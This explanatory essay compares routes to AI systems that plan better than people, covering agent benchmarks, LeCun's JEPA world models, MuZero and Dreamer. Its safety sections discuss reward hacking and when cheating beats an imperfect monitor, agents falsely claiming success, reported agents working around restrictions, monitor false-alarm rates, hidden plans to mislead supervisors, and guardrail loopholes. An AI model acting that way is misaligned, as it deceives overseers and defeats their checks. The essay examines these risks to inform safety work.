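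Mathematics also suits current agents very well. The proof checker Lean rejects an invalid step immediately, a failed attempt harms nobody, and an agent can try again as often as its budget allows. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest maths problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding happens only once, so if the florist cancels the day before, an agent can't try many responses and keep the one that works best.

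### Plans that fail without warning

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested planning in a simulated kitchen with 77 possible actions and 262 objects. A model received a recipe and had to write out every action in advance, about 27 per dish on average. The simulator then carried out the plan and checked for two kinds of error. Some errors stop the plan at once, such as chopping a lettuce that is still in the fridge. Others cause no visible problem when they happen, such as slicing raw chicken and then using the same unwashed board for salad. Every action succeeds, but the salad is contaminated and no later step can fix it.

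Lu and colleagues also tried telling the models to predict the effects of each action, check for hazards and revise the action if necessary before going on. These are the results for the three leading commercial models they tested.

| Model | Plans without errors | Plans with a silent error | Without errors, when predicting effects first | With a silent error, when predicting effects first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
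| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 56% | 54% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 32% | 24% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 29% | 52% | 20% |

The improvement suggests that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 already had much of the necessary knowledge but didn't use it unless prompted. The part of the instruction about tracking everything's location mainly prevented the visible errors, while the part about checking for hazards mainly prevented the silent ones.

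Feedback helps agents a lot with software, but it did not help with silent errors. When GPT-5.4 worked step by step and saw the simulator's response after each step, visible errors fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but silent errors rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The simulator did not flag silent errors, and the extra steps the model took to correct visible ones created more chances for contamination.

SIMMER checks plans against a set of rules and doesn't compare them with people's plans. Many cooks would also make mistakes if they had to write down 27 actions in advance and could hold only one object at a time. The models tested date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. But silent errors also occur in real offices, where an agent that emails a price list to the wrong customers will get no error message.

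### Repeated tries and real work

At its 50% horizon, an agent fails half the time, but its failures are spread unevenly across tasks. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer can avoid the tasks the model is known to always fail, but needs to check its work every time on the inconsistent ones. In Humanity's First Exam, even the best models' scores also fell when they had to be right repeatedly.

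An agent's horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. The hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks to measure them accurately.

Figures from inside AI companies are much lower than those from METR's tasks. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results also vary by task, and Udinmwen reports that the agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

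Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated 80% horizons from such data. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times longer for the same models. Naam also found that OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict.

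Part of the gap arises because METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while a researcher's request may depend on a conversation from last week. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

Impossible tasks could explain more of it, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the requests at a company couldn't be done, perhaps because the data no longer existed, the invented agent's 80% horizon would fall from two hours to 30 minutes, even though the agent was no worse. A fair comparison would give the same requests to people new to the company, because some of those people would fail too. Naam is still right that METR's chart doesn't show how long a job an employer can safely hand over.

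### Checkable and open-ended tasks

METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's best designs as borderline, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below the standard. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

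In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect the speed of its effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

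Much of the gap comes from how the models are trained. A program can check a proof or a piece of software thousands of times an hour, but nobody can check as quickly whether a new research direction was a good choice, because the result may take two years and depend on many other things. Developers can ask people or another model to judge the plan instead, but then training rewards plans that look good to the judge.

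Forecasts depend mainly on how much skill carries over from checkable tasks to other tasks. Habits such as testing an assumption or abandoning a bad approach should be useful almost everywhere, and the borderline result from Opus 5.5 is weak evidence that they are. METR has only a few tasks that aren't checkable, so it can't yet measure how fast models are improving at them.

### Why many forecasters put these agents first

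Language-model agents have more money and computing power behind them than most other kinds of AI system, especially robots. Companies already pay for agents that write software, so developers earn something from each improvement in planning before a general planner is finished. Recommenders are profitable too, but most of their revenue doesn't come from better planning.

The agents' broad skills are another advantage. A program such as MuZero plans extremely well within a game but has no knowledge of other work, such as budgeting. A language model starts with some knowledge of nearly every kind of work, so developers can concentrate on making it plan for longer and more reliably. They can often connect it to a new tool by describing the tool in words.

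The third reason is that agents can help build their successors. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

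METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz reports this estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. METR thought that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). More staff or chips could also raise the pace.

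Mowshowitz concludes that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Naam argues that the scenario overstates real task lengths by more than 100 times. Both could be right about what they measured. Research can speed up a great deal even if each agent needs new instructions every 15 minutes, because one researcher can supervise several agents. But full automation requires agents to choose the research directions, which is the kind of judgement they are worst at.

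AI research by language-model agents would also speed up work on rival designs. An agent that can write a simulator and analyse a failed training run is as useful to a robotics laboratory as to a language-model company. Robotics would probably speed up less than work on a new learning algorithm that researchers can test entirely in software, because agents can't do much to shorten physical trials. So even if language-model agents never become the best planners, they may help to invent the system that does, and their developers would probably be among the first to have it. Some researchers, such as Steven Byrnes, expect a different kind of system to overtake language-model agents.

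### Safety priorities if language-model agents lead

Alignment training would be the first priority, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check. Suppose honest work on a hard task succeeds 30% of the time, while cheating always passes unless a monitor catches it, in which case it earns nothing. Cheating then earns more on average unless the monitor catches at least 70% of it. Training with a monitor that catches only clumsy cheating also teaches the model to cheat cleverly. Developers should therefore look for ways to cheat before they use a task in training, and remove tasks they can't secure. They also need to reward an agent for reporting that it couldn't finish, or it will learn to claim success falsely instead of admitting failure.

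In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Monitoring is meant to catch this, usually by having another model read what an agent writes and does. But if a company's agents take a million actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 10,000 alarms a day, of which 95 are real. People can't investigate them all carefully. Sorting actions by whether anyone could undo them would be more practical. An agent could edit a draft freely but would need approval to delete records, send money or change its own monitoring. SIMMER's silent errors are a reason to require approval even when an agent has no harmful goal.

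Interpretability research would matter most when a model's written reasoning leaves out its real plan. The rhyming experiment showed that researchers can sometimes find a plan in a network before the model acts on it, and change it. But they knew roughly where to look and what a plan for a couplet would contain. A plan to mislead a supervisor over several weeks could take many forms, and the agent might store parts of it in notes and files outside the network. Researchers could practise by training models to have hidden goals and asking colleagues to find them.

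Outside evaluators would need to check all of this. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought the monitoring was weaker than it appeared, based on examples that the public version left out.

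The argument that models are safe because their capabilities are limited gets weaker with every new model. If the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it roughly triples in the six months that evaluators might spend building harder tests. Developers could agree in advance on the capability level at which they would stop relying on this argument, and on what evidence about alignment and monitoring they would then need before training or deploying anything stronger.

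Evaluators also need the freedom to publish their evidence. When METR assessed research at Anthropic, the company let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Where evidence must stay secret for commercial reasons, a second evaluator or a government body could see all of it and report whether it supports the conclusions.

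## Systems that learn to predict from video

Yann LeCun thinks that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, and that AI should learn mainly by watching the world. At a conference in July 2026, he argued that a child learns more from watching than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. LeCun often supports this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second, which gives

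$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}.$$

This is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since two successive moments in a kitchen look almost the same. A child can also learn from one sentence that a mushroom is poisonous, which they can't safely find out by watching. LeCun's argument is stronger for things people rarely write down, such as how far a cup can tilt before it falls over.

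### LeCun's architecture

LeCun described a complete design in a 2022 position paper. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, lecture slides on the paper, Wollowski (2024) quotes its aim of building machines that act on "intrinsic objectives" instead of external rewards. Suppose a household robot with this design has to carry a pan of hot soup to the table.

1. Perception turns the camera images into an estimate of the current state. The pan is full, and a toddler is standing by the fridge.
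2. The world model predicts the state that would follow from each possible action.
3. The cost module gives each predicted state a number, and lower is better. The designers fix one part of it, which might penalise spills and collisions. Another part, the critic, learns to estimate costs that lie further ahead than the world model looks.
4. The actor proposes a sequence of actions and keeps changing it to reduce the predicted cost.
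5. Memory stores past and predicted states with their costs. The robot can then take account of the toddler when she is hidden behind the table, and the critic can learn from what happened.

A further part, the configurator, adjusts the others to suit the task. In symbols, the actor looks for the actions a<sub>0</sub>, a<sub>1</sub> and so on that minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t),$$

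where f is the world model, C is the cost and s<sub>t</sub> is the state at step t. This is the same kind of problem as the robot with the glasses of water, with costs in place of rewards. Planning every movement would be slow, so the actor can also learn to copy its own successful plans, much as a driver stops thinking about changing gear.

### Predicting a summary instead of pixels

The world model is the hardest part to build. A video generator predicts every pixel, including many that nobody could predict. If a ball rolls past a tree on a windy day, most of the changing pixels belong to leaves. When a leaf covers a pixel half the time, the guess with the lowest average squared error is a color halfway between leaf and sky, so the predicted image is blurry. According to The Decoder, LeCun has called generators such as OpenAI's Sora a dead end on the path to machine intelligence.

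His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder summarizes each moment of video as a list of numbers, which can describe the ball and leave out the leaves. A predictor then estimates the next summary from the current one.

But the system can easily reduce its error without predicting any better, because it also produces the summaries that it has to predict. If the encoder made every number ten times smaller, the squared error would fall a hundredfold. If it gave every moment the same summary, which researchers call collapse, the error would be zero but the summaries would be useless.

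Meta's V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by keeping a second copy of the encoder, which supplies the summaries to be predicted. The copy's parameters are a running average of the first encoder's, and training can't adjust them directly to make the task easier. This works in practice, although researchers have only a limited theory of why, according to Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*. Their own system uses a simpler rule, which minimises

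$$\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z).$$

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted summary ẑ and the actual summary z. The second is a penalty on the whole collection of summaries, Z, and λ sets its strength. The system calculates the penalty by measuring the summaries along 1,024 random directions and checking whether the values along each one form a bell curve. If every summary were the same, the values along each direction would be identical and the penalty would be large.

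LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than world models that rely on a large pretrained vision model, and its results on simple simulated tasks were competitive.

A basic JEPA also predicts only one future. That is good enough for leaves, but not for the toddler, who might step left or right. LeCun's 2022 design includes an extra variable to represent such alternatives. *From Generation to Simulation* reports that, as of August 2026, a version of JEPA that assigns probabilities to different futures had been studied only in theory and in toy experiments.

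### V-JEPA 2 and its successors

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) report the best-documented test of LeCun's approach on real robots. They first trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each clip and having the system predict summaries of the missing parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with records of its movements. The recordings included failures, and no attempt was labeled as a success or a failure.

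To give the arm a task, the researchers show the system a picture of the desired result. The system tries hundreds of possible actions in its world model, keeps the ones whose predicted summaries are closest to the picture's, and samples new actions near those. After ten rounds it carries out the best action, observes the scene again and repeats the process. Assran and colleagues tested this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learns by imitation.

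| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere else | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it somewhere else | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each action of the robot arm. NVIDIA's Cosmos, which generates video, took four minutes per action, and the arm never picked up and placed an object when using it. A pick-and-place task allowed 18 actions, so planning all of them took about five minutes with V-JEPA 2 and more than an hour with Cosmos.

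These are good results for so little robot data, but they involve very little planning. In the timed comparison, both systems looked only one action ahead. For picking and placing, people supplied two intermediate pictures, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. They had therefore already divided the task into steps. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that as predictions get longer, errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. They also had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

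Researchers have since worked on these weaknesses. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the V-JEPA encoder but trains the predictor on a much larger mixture of demonstrations from different robots. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) addresses long plans by stacking several world models. Each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, the next level plans how to reach the first point on that route, and the bottom level chooses the movements.

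One test of this method used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to find its way through a maze. A single-level model succeeded 18% of the time, while a three-level model succeeded 73% of the time with less computation. The higher levels kept the ant's position but lost the exact pose of its legs, which move too quickly to predict far ahead. The three-level model did badly on a block-pushing task, though, probably because the recordings were too short to train it well. The method also improved plans when applied to recordings of real robots, but no robot carried those plans out.

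*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that when a JEPA learns to predict a summary of a single frame, as one common type does, that summary can't contain velocity. A photograph of a ball in mid-air, for example, doesn't show whether it is rising or falling. Tests on published models confirmed this limitation. Separating position from motion fixed the problem and improved planning, so the fault is in one training method, not in LeCun's whole approach.

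### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris. He wants to build systems that understand the physical world, have lasting memory, reason and "plan complex action sequences" (Fortune, 2025). The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Bloomberg Government, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026).

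AMI's public output so far is research, including H-JEPA, which its staff wrote with university colleagues. Its first partner is Nabla, which makes software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients. In September, AMI's head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The encyclopaedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* says nobody expects a product for around five years. AMI could be further ahead than its publications suggest, but it has no customers to tell it where its planning fails.

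*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports that in a study LeCun and Randall Balestriero published in October 2026, a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. The result supports LeCun's view that the right data can matter more than size. It is weaker evidence about planning, because a system with a good picture of the world still has to find a good sequence of actions.

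### Generated worlds

Google DeepMind uses the approach that LeCun rejects. Its Genie 3 model, from August 2025, turns a written description into a world that a user can explore, and generates each frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action. Google DeepMind said that the model's visual memory goes back about one minute and that these worlds stay consistent for a few minutes. A few minutes is long enough for a robot to practise opening a door, but not cooking a meal.

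SIMA 2, a game-playing agent, has followed instructions in worlds that Genie 3 had just created and improved through its own practice in them. But it is built on Gemini, so it is not an example of video models replacing language models. Dreamer 4, another Google DeepMind system, practised inside a learned video model of the game Minecraft. It then found diamonds in the real game, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, though it succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts.

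Generating detailed video for every user is expensive. The start-up Odyssey needs one NVIDIA H200 chip, which can cost $40,000, for each person using its Odyssey 2 model, according to *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'* (Goldman, 2026). JEPA avoids most of this cost because it doesn't generate video.

### Does the physics hold up?

Realistic video can still show impossible events. Physics-IQ, a benchmark from early 2025, gives a model the start of a filmed event, such as a ball rolling into a row of dominoes, and compares the model's continuation with the real footage. A score of 100 means the continuation matches the footage as closely as a second filming of the same event would. The best model in the first tests scored below 30. Sora's videos were the hardest to tell from real ones, but Sora scored only 10. A newer model reached 56 within months, so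 these scores go out of date quickly.

Other tests measure surprise by showing a model a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that vanishes while hidden behind a screen, and checking which causes the larger prediction error. The original V-JEPA picked out the impossible event 98% of the time on IntPhys, a simple benchmark. When Meta released the harder IntPhys 2 in 2025, video models did little better than guessing, while people were almost always right. LeWorldModel passed a surprise test, but in simple simulated scenes.

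Language models have had trouble with motion too. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* cites a 2025 benchmark on which models that read images and text distinguished paths of movement with "near-random accuracy". Neither approach has a clear lead in everyday physics.

### LeCun's forecasts and what happened

LeCun's predictions about language models have mostly been wrong. In January 2022, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained on text, however large, would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models soon answered questions about this correctly.

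In talks in 2023, he argued that errors would make long answers unreliable. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

If e is 0.01%, LeCun's formula gives an answer of 100,000 tokens about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being right. But agents can reread their work, run tests and correct mistakes, so few errors are irreversible. A computer verified every line of the 17-million-line proof that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The formula now describes video models better than it describes agents, because video models often can't detect when a long prediction has gone wrong.

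GPT-6 Astra can already do simple tasks with a robotic arm, although it usually fails at precise ones. It is therefore too strong to say, as Goldman reports LeCun did in 2026, that systems that manipulate language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". LeCun's criticism is more accurate for vision, which still accounts for most of the leading models' errors on questions that people find easy.

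At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted that something else would replace the current type of language model at the centre of AI systems within three to five years. That forecast is still open, and its period ends in January 2030.

### Could this route come first?

The main argument for video is that there is so much of it, but most video doesn't record the actions that caused what it shows. V-JEPA 2 suggests this problem is manageable for physical movement, because 62 hours of robot data were enough to connect actions with their effects.

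Intentions are much harder to recover from video. A woman who opens a cupboard, closes it and leaves the house may have run out of coffee or may have been checking for mice. In a video of a board meeting, the important action might be a decision to sell the company, and the reasons for it might appear only in the minutes. People explain their reasons in text far more often than they show them on camera, which gives language models an advantage at planning anything that depends on other people.

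It is also unclear how far a better physical model would help with general planning. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) reports that Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that anyone knows what a world model has to include, or whether an internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence. Angjoo Kanazawa of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that language models already have "a very good world model", though researchers don't understand how it works. She thinks the open problem is building a system that continuously updates its understanding from what it sees.

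On present evidence, systems that learn to predict from video are unlikely to be the first to plan better than people across many kinds of work. Their best results are in planning a few seconds of movement or navigating a simulated maze, while language-model agents finish tasks that take people days. They have a better chance of leading at handling objects, where seconds matter and words help little. Kanazawa suggests combining a language model, which would communicate and supply common sense, with an explicit world model that keeps track of space and time. The companies that build language models could develop such a system.

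LeCun's case would be much stronger if a robot that had learned from video could do an unfamiliar task of 50 or more steps without people giving it pictures of the intermediate stages. It would also help if results kept improving with more video at a rate researchers could predict.

### Can guardrails be unbreakable?

LeCun thinks his design would also be safer. A language model learns during training to refuse harmful requests, and a clever prompt can sometimes get around that. In LeCun's design, the system acts only by minimising its costs, so engineers can build in guardrails that no prompt can change. The actor would minimise the cost of the task subject to

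$$G_k(s_t) \le 0 \quad \text{for every guardrail } k \text{ and every step } t,$$

where G<sub>k</sub> is above zero whenever a predicted state breaks guardrail k. For example, one guardrail could forbid the robot from bringing hot soup within a metre of a child. LeCun has also rejected calls to pause AI and warned that safety fears could entrench the industry's dominant companies, according to French Tech Journal.

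This design lets engineers inspect a plan's predicted results before the robot moves, which is a real advantage. But the guardrail applies to predicted states, and the predictions can be wrong. Searching for the best plan makes this worse. Suppose the actor considers 800 plans, of which 400 would really bring the soup too close to the child, and the world model wrongly predicts a safe distance for 1% of those. Four dangerous plans then pass the guardrail. If they are quicker than the safe ones, perhaps because they cut past the fridge, the actor will choose one of them. The actor could therefore choose a dangerous plan almost every time, even if the world model misses only 1% of dangerous plans.

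JEPA adds a difficulty of its own because its summaries leave out details that a guardrail may need. For example, a guardrail can't protect a child's fingers if the summary doesn't include them. H-JEPA's higher levels lose the pose of the ant's legs, so a rule about where the legs may go would have to apply at the bottom level. A speed limit wouldn't work with summaries that contain no velocity.

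The objective can also be wrong even if all the system's predictions are correct. A robot required to keep soup at least a metre from a toddler could do so by shutting her in the garden. Engineers could forbid that too, but only if they thought of it, and a better planner will find more loopholes. So "unbreakable" can only mean that the system never knowingly chooses a plan that breaks the rules as written.

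If LeCun is right, the most useful research is on writing guardrails and proving that the actor obeys them. Engineers would need to express "don't frighten the child" as a calculation on a list of numbers, and to check that nothing, including the system's own learning, can alter the cost module. They would also need to interpret the summaries. Zhang, Terver and colleagues trained decoders that turn summaries back into pictures, which is a start, but a decoder can add plausible details that the summary doesn't contain.

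If the critics are right, testing the world model matters more. Testers should concentrate on the plans the actor selects, because a test on random plans would have found the model in the soup example 99% reliable at spotting danger. The world model should output an estimate of its uncertainty, so that the robot can slow down or ask for help. A second world model trained on different data could check each plan, but it would help only if the two models made different mistakes. The robot could also stop whenever events differed sharply from its predictions, as in the surprise tests, though with hot soup that might be too late.

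## Systems that learn by trial and error, and the forecast of brain-like AI

For years, AI systems have planned better than people in settings with fixed rules and a clear score. They learned to do this through reinforcement learning, often without human examples. Some researchers expect a descendant of these systems, rather than a language model, to be the first general planner to surpass people.

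### How MuZero plans

MuZero, the game-playing program DeepMind introduced in 2019, plans with a world model it learned from its own games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* describes three functions, all neural networks.

1. The representation function turns recent board positions or screen images into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
2. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
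3. The prediction function takes a hidden state and estimates how promising each move is (the policy) and how well the game will turn out (the value).

The system is trained only to predict rewards, values and moves from the hidden state, so the hidden state doesn't have to resemble the real board. It can leave out anything that doesn't affect play, such as the scenery in a video game.

Before each real move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures, one pass at a time. Each pass starts from the current position and keeps following the move with the highest score until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. The score of move a is

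$$Q(a) + P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}\left(1.25+\log\frac{N+19{,}653}{19{,}652}\right).$$

Q(a) is the average value the search has found after the move, or zero if it hasn't tried the move. P(a) is the policy's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours promising moves that the search has rarely tried. In a short search the logarithm is almost zero, so the bracket is about 1.25.

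Suppose MuZero is playing solitaire and can move a queen or a jack. Its policy assigns a probability of 60% to the queen and 40% to the jack. Predicted values run from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and the ones below are invented.

| Pass | Queen's score | Jack's score | Move followed | Value predicted at the end of the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Queen (a tie, so take the likelier move) | 0.5 |
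| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | Queen | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.71 | Jack | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.23 | Jack | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.08 | Jack | 0.9 |

On the second pass, the queen scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 1/2 × 1.25 = 0.88 and the jack scores 0.4 × 1 × 1.25 = 0.50. The search therefore looks one move further along the queen's branch and finds a bad position, which lowers the queen's average to 0.3. On the third pass it tries the jack, which turns out much better. After five passes it has followed the jack three times and the queen twice. MuZero picks its real move in proportion to these counts, so it now plays the jack 60% of the time instead of 40%.

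MuZero trains on records of its own games. It takes a position from a record, runs the next five real moves through the dynamics function, and adjusts all three functions to bring the policy closer to the search's counts, the value closer to the final result, and the reward closer to the points scored. In the solitaire example, training would make the policy favour the jack from the start, and the next search could use its passes to look further ahead.

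With 800 passes per move, MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero in chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and slightly exceeded it in Go. AlphaZero was already superhuman at all three, but engineers had given it the rules. Across 57 Atari video games, MuZero's median margin over random play was about 20 times that of human testers. It beat the previous best program, which had no world model, in 42 of the 57.

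Planning mattered much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its search time rose to ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as during training. In Atari, the gains stopped at around 100 search passes, and MuZero played well even with one pass, which amounts to following its policy. Search apparently helped mainly during training, by improving the policy. A superhuman Atari score is therefore weaker evidence of superhuman planning than a superhuman Go rating.

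### Practice inside a learned world

The Dreamer systems use a world model for practice. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which also has an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates future reward. Dreamer plays the real game for a while and trains its world model on the recordings. Then the actor practises inside the model, starting from a recorded moment. It chooses an action, receives the model's prediction of what follows, and repeats this for 16 steps. The critic estimates the reward that would come after those steps, and training makes the actor's more successful choices more likely.

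Dreamer compares possible futures only during training. In the real game, the actor picks each action immediately, without searching ahead.

Sixteen steps is less than a second in Minecraft, a video game in which an experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond. Dreamer can learn such a long task because it earns rewards for a sequence of 12 items, including an iron pickaxe, and the critic learns that each item makes the next one reachable. Every Dreamer agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on the game found a diamond within 100 million steps. No earlier program had found one without human examples or a planned series of lessons. Training took nine days on one GPU, but 100 million steps is about 58 days of non-stop play. Danijar Hafner, who invented Dreamer, told Scientific American in 2025 that it was a "significant step towards general AI systems".

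The next version, Dreamer 4, had to learn without playing the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) trained it in three phases on 2,541 hours of recorded human play.

1. The world model learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The actor learned to imitate the players, and another part learned to predict rewards.
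3. The actor practised inside the world model, where it could improve on what the players had done.

In 1,000 tests of an hour each in the real game, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a model trained on text and images, learned from the same recordings by imitation alone and made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4's practice inside its world model helped most with the hardest items.

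But people supplied the long-range plan, a fixed list of instructions that set which item Dreamer 4 worked towards next during the tests. Its world model also has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. As of late November 2026, Hafner's website listed no later version. Hafner has left Google DeepMind and now runs Embo, a company that is building a "brain" for general-purpose robots.

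### Why games were the easy case

MuZero learned without being given the rules, but it could still practice on the real game. It trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, or more than ten years of continuous play. This took only 12 hours because a computer can run many copies of a game at once, each much faster than a person plays.

A system that learned to run a restaurant by trial and error would have no such copies. Each experiment with the menu or wages would take weeks, and customers who got food poisoning would not come back. The reward would also be unclear. An Atari game shows a score, but a month's profit is a poor measure of how well a restaurant is run, since the owner could raise it by skipping repairs.

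Ordinary reinforcement learning also transfers little from one task to another. Oh points out that what the system learns is tied to one task and one reward, so it has to start again on a new task, whereas a world model can be reused with a different reward. For example, a model that predicts how diners react to prices would help a restaurant raise profit, reduce waste or open a second branch.

Dreamer 4 shows how developers might get such a model. It learned from 2,541 hours of Minecraft video even when only 100 hours included the players' actions, and by one measure of accuracy it kept 85% of the benefit of a full record. In principle, a similar system could learn from ordinary web videos. But the agent would exploit any faults in the model, as the robot with the soup did. If the simulated diners never notice smaller portions, the robot will keep shrinking them. Zidan and colleagues list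 the build-up of prediction errors and the move from simulation to reality among the field's unsolved problems.

### Byrnes's forecast

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects this branch to overtake language models anyway. He thinks today's reinforcement learners are poor in many ways, but that the human brain works on similar principles, so a much better version must be possible. This "brain-like AGI", as he calls it, would have an actor, a critic and a world model, as Dreamer does, but would learn the world model with a better algorithm. Byrnes has some ideas about that algorithm but won't publish them, because he thinks nobody is ready to make such a system safe.

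In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) argues that only two known methods could explain how an AI does very difficult things. One is imitation, in which the system predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same. The other, which he calls consequentialism, is to search for actions that bring about a desired result, and it includes both reinforcement learning and planning.

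Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their ability from imitation, even after reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A model learning from text gets the right answer at every word, but in reinforcement learning it may work for several minutes and learn only whether its final answer was right. Byrnes cites research in which models, before this training, usually found the right answer at least once in a thousand tries. If so, reinforcement learning mostly taught them to pick one try out of a thousand, which takes about ten bits of information (2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024). He adds that companies may have better methods that outsiders don't know about.

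Byrnes argues mainly from what people have achieved without a teacher. Since about 30,000 BC, people with much the same brains have invented writing, mathematics and industry, each generation building on the last. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. He thinks they would not produce anything comparable, because they couldn't keep adding new ideas to what they know.

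Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) defines it as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and says people are still better at it than AI. Someone who explains a company's filing system to a language model on Monday usually has to explain it again on Tuesday, unless the surrounding software saved notes.

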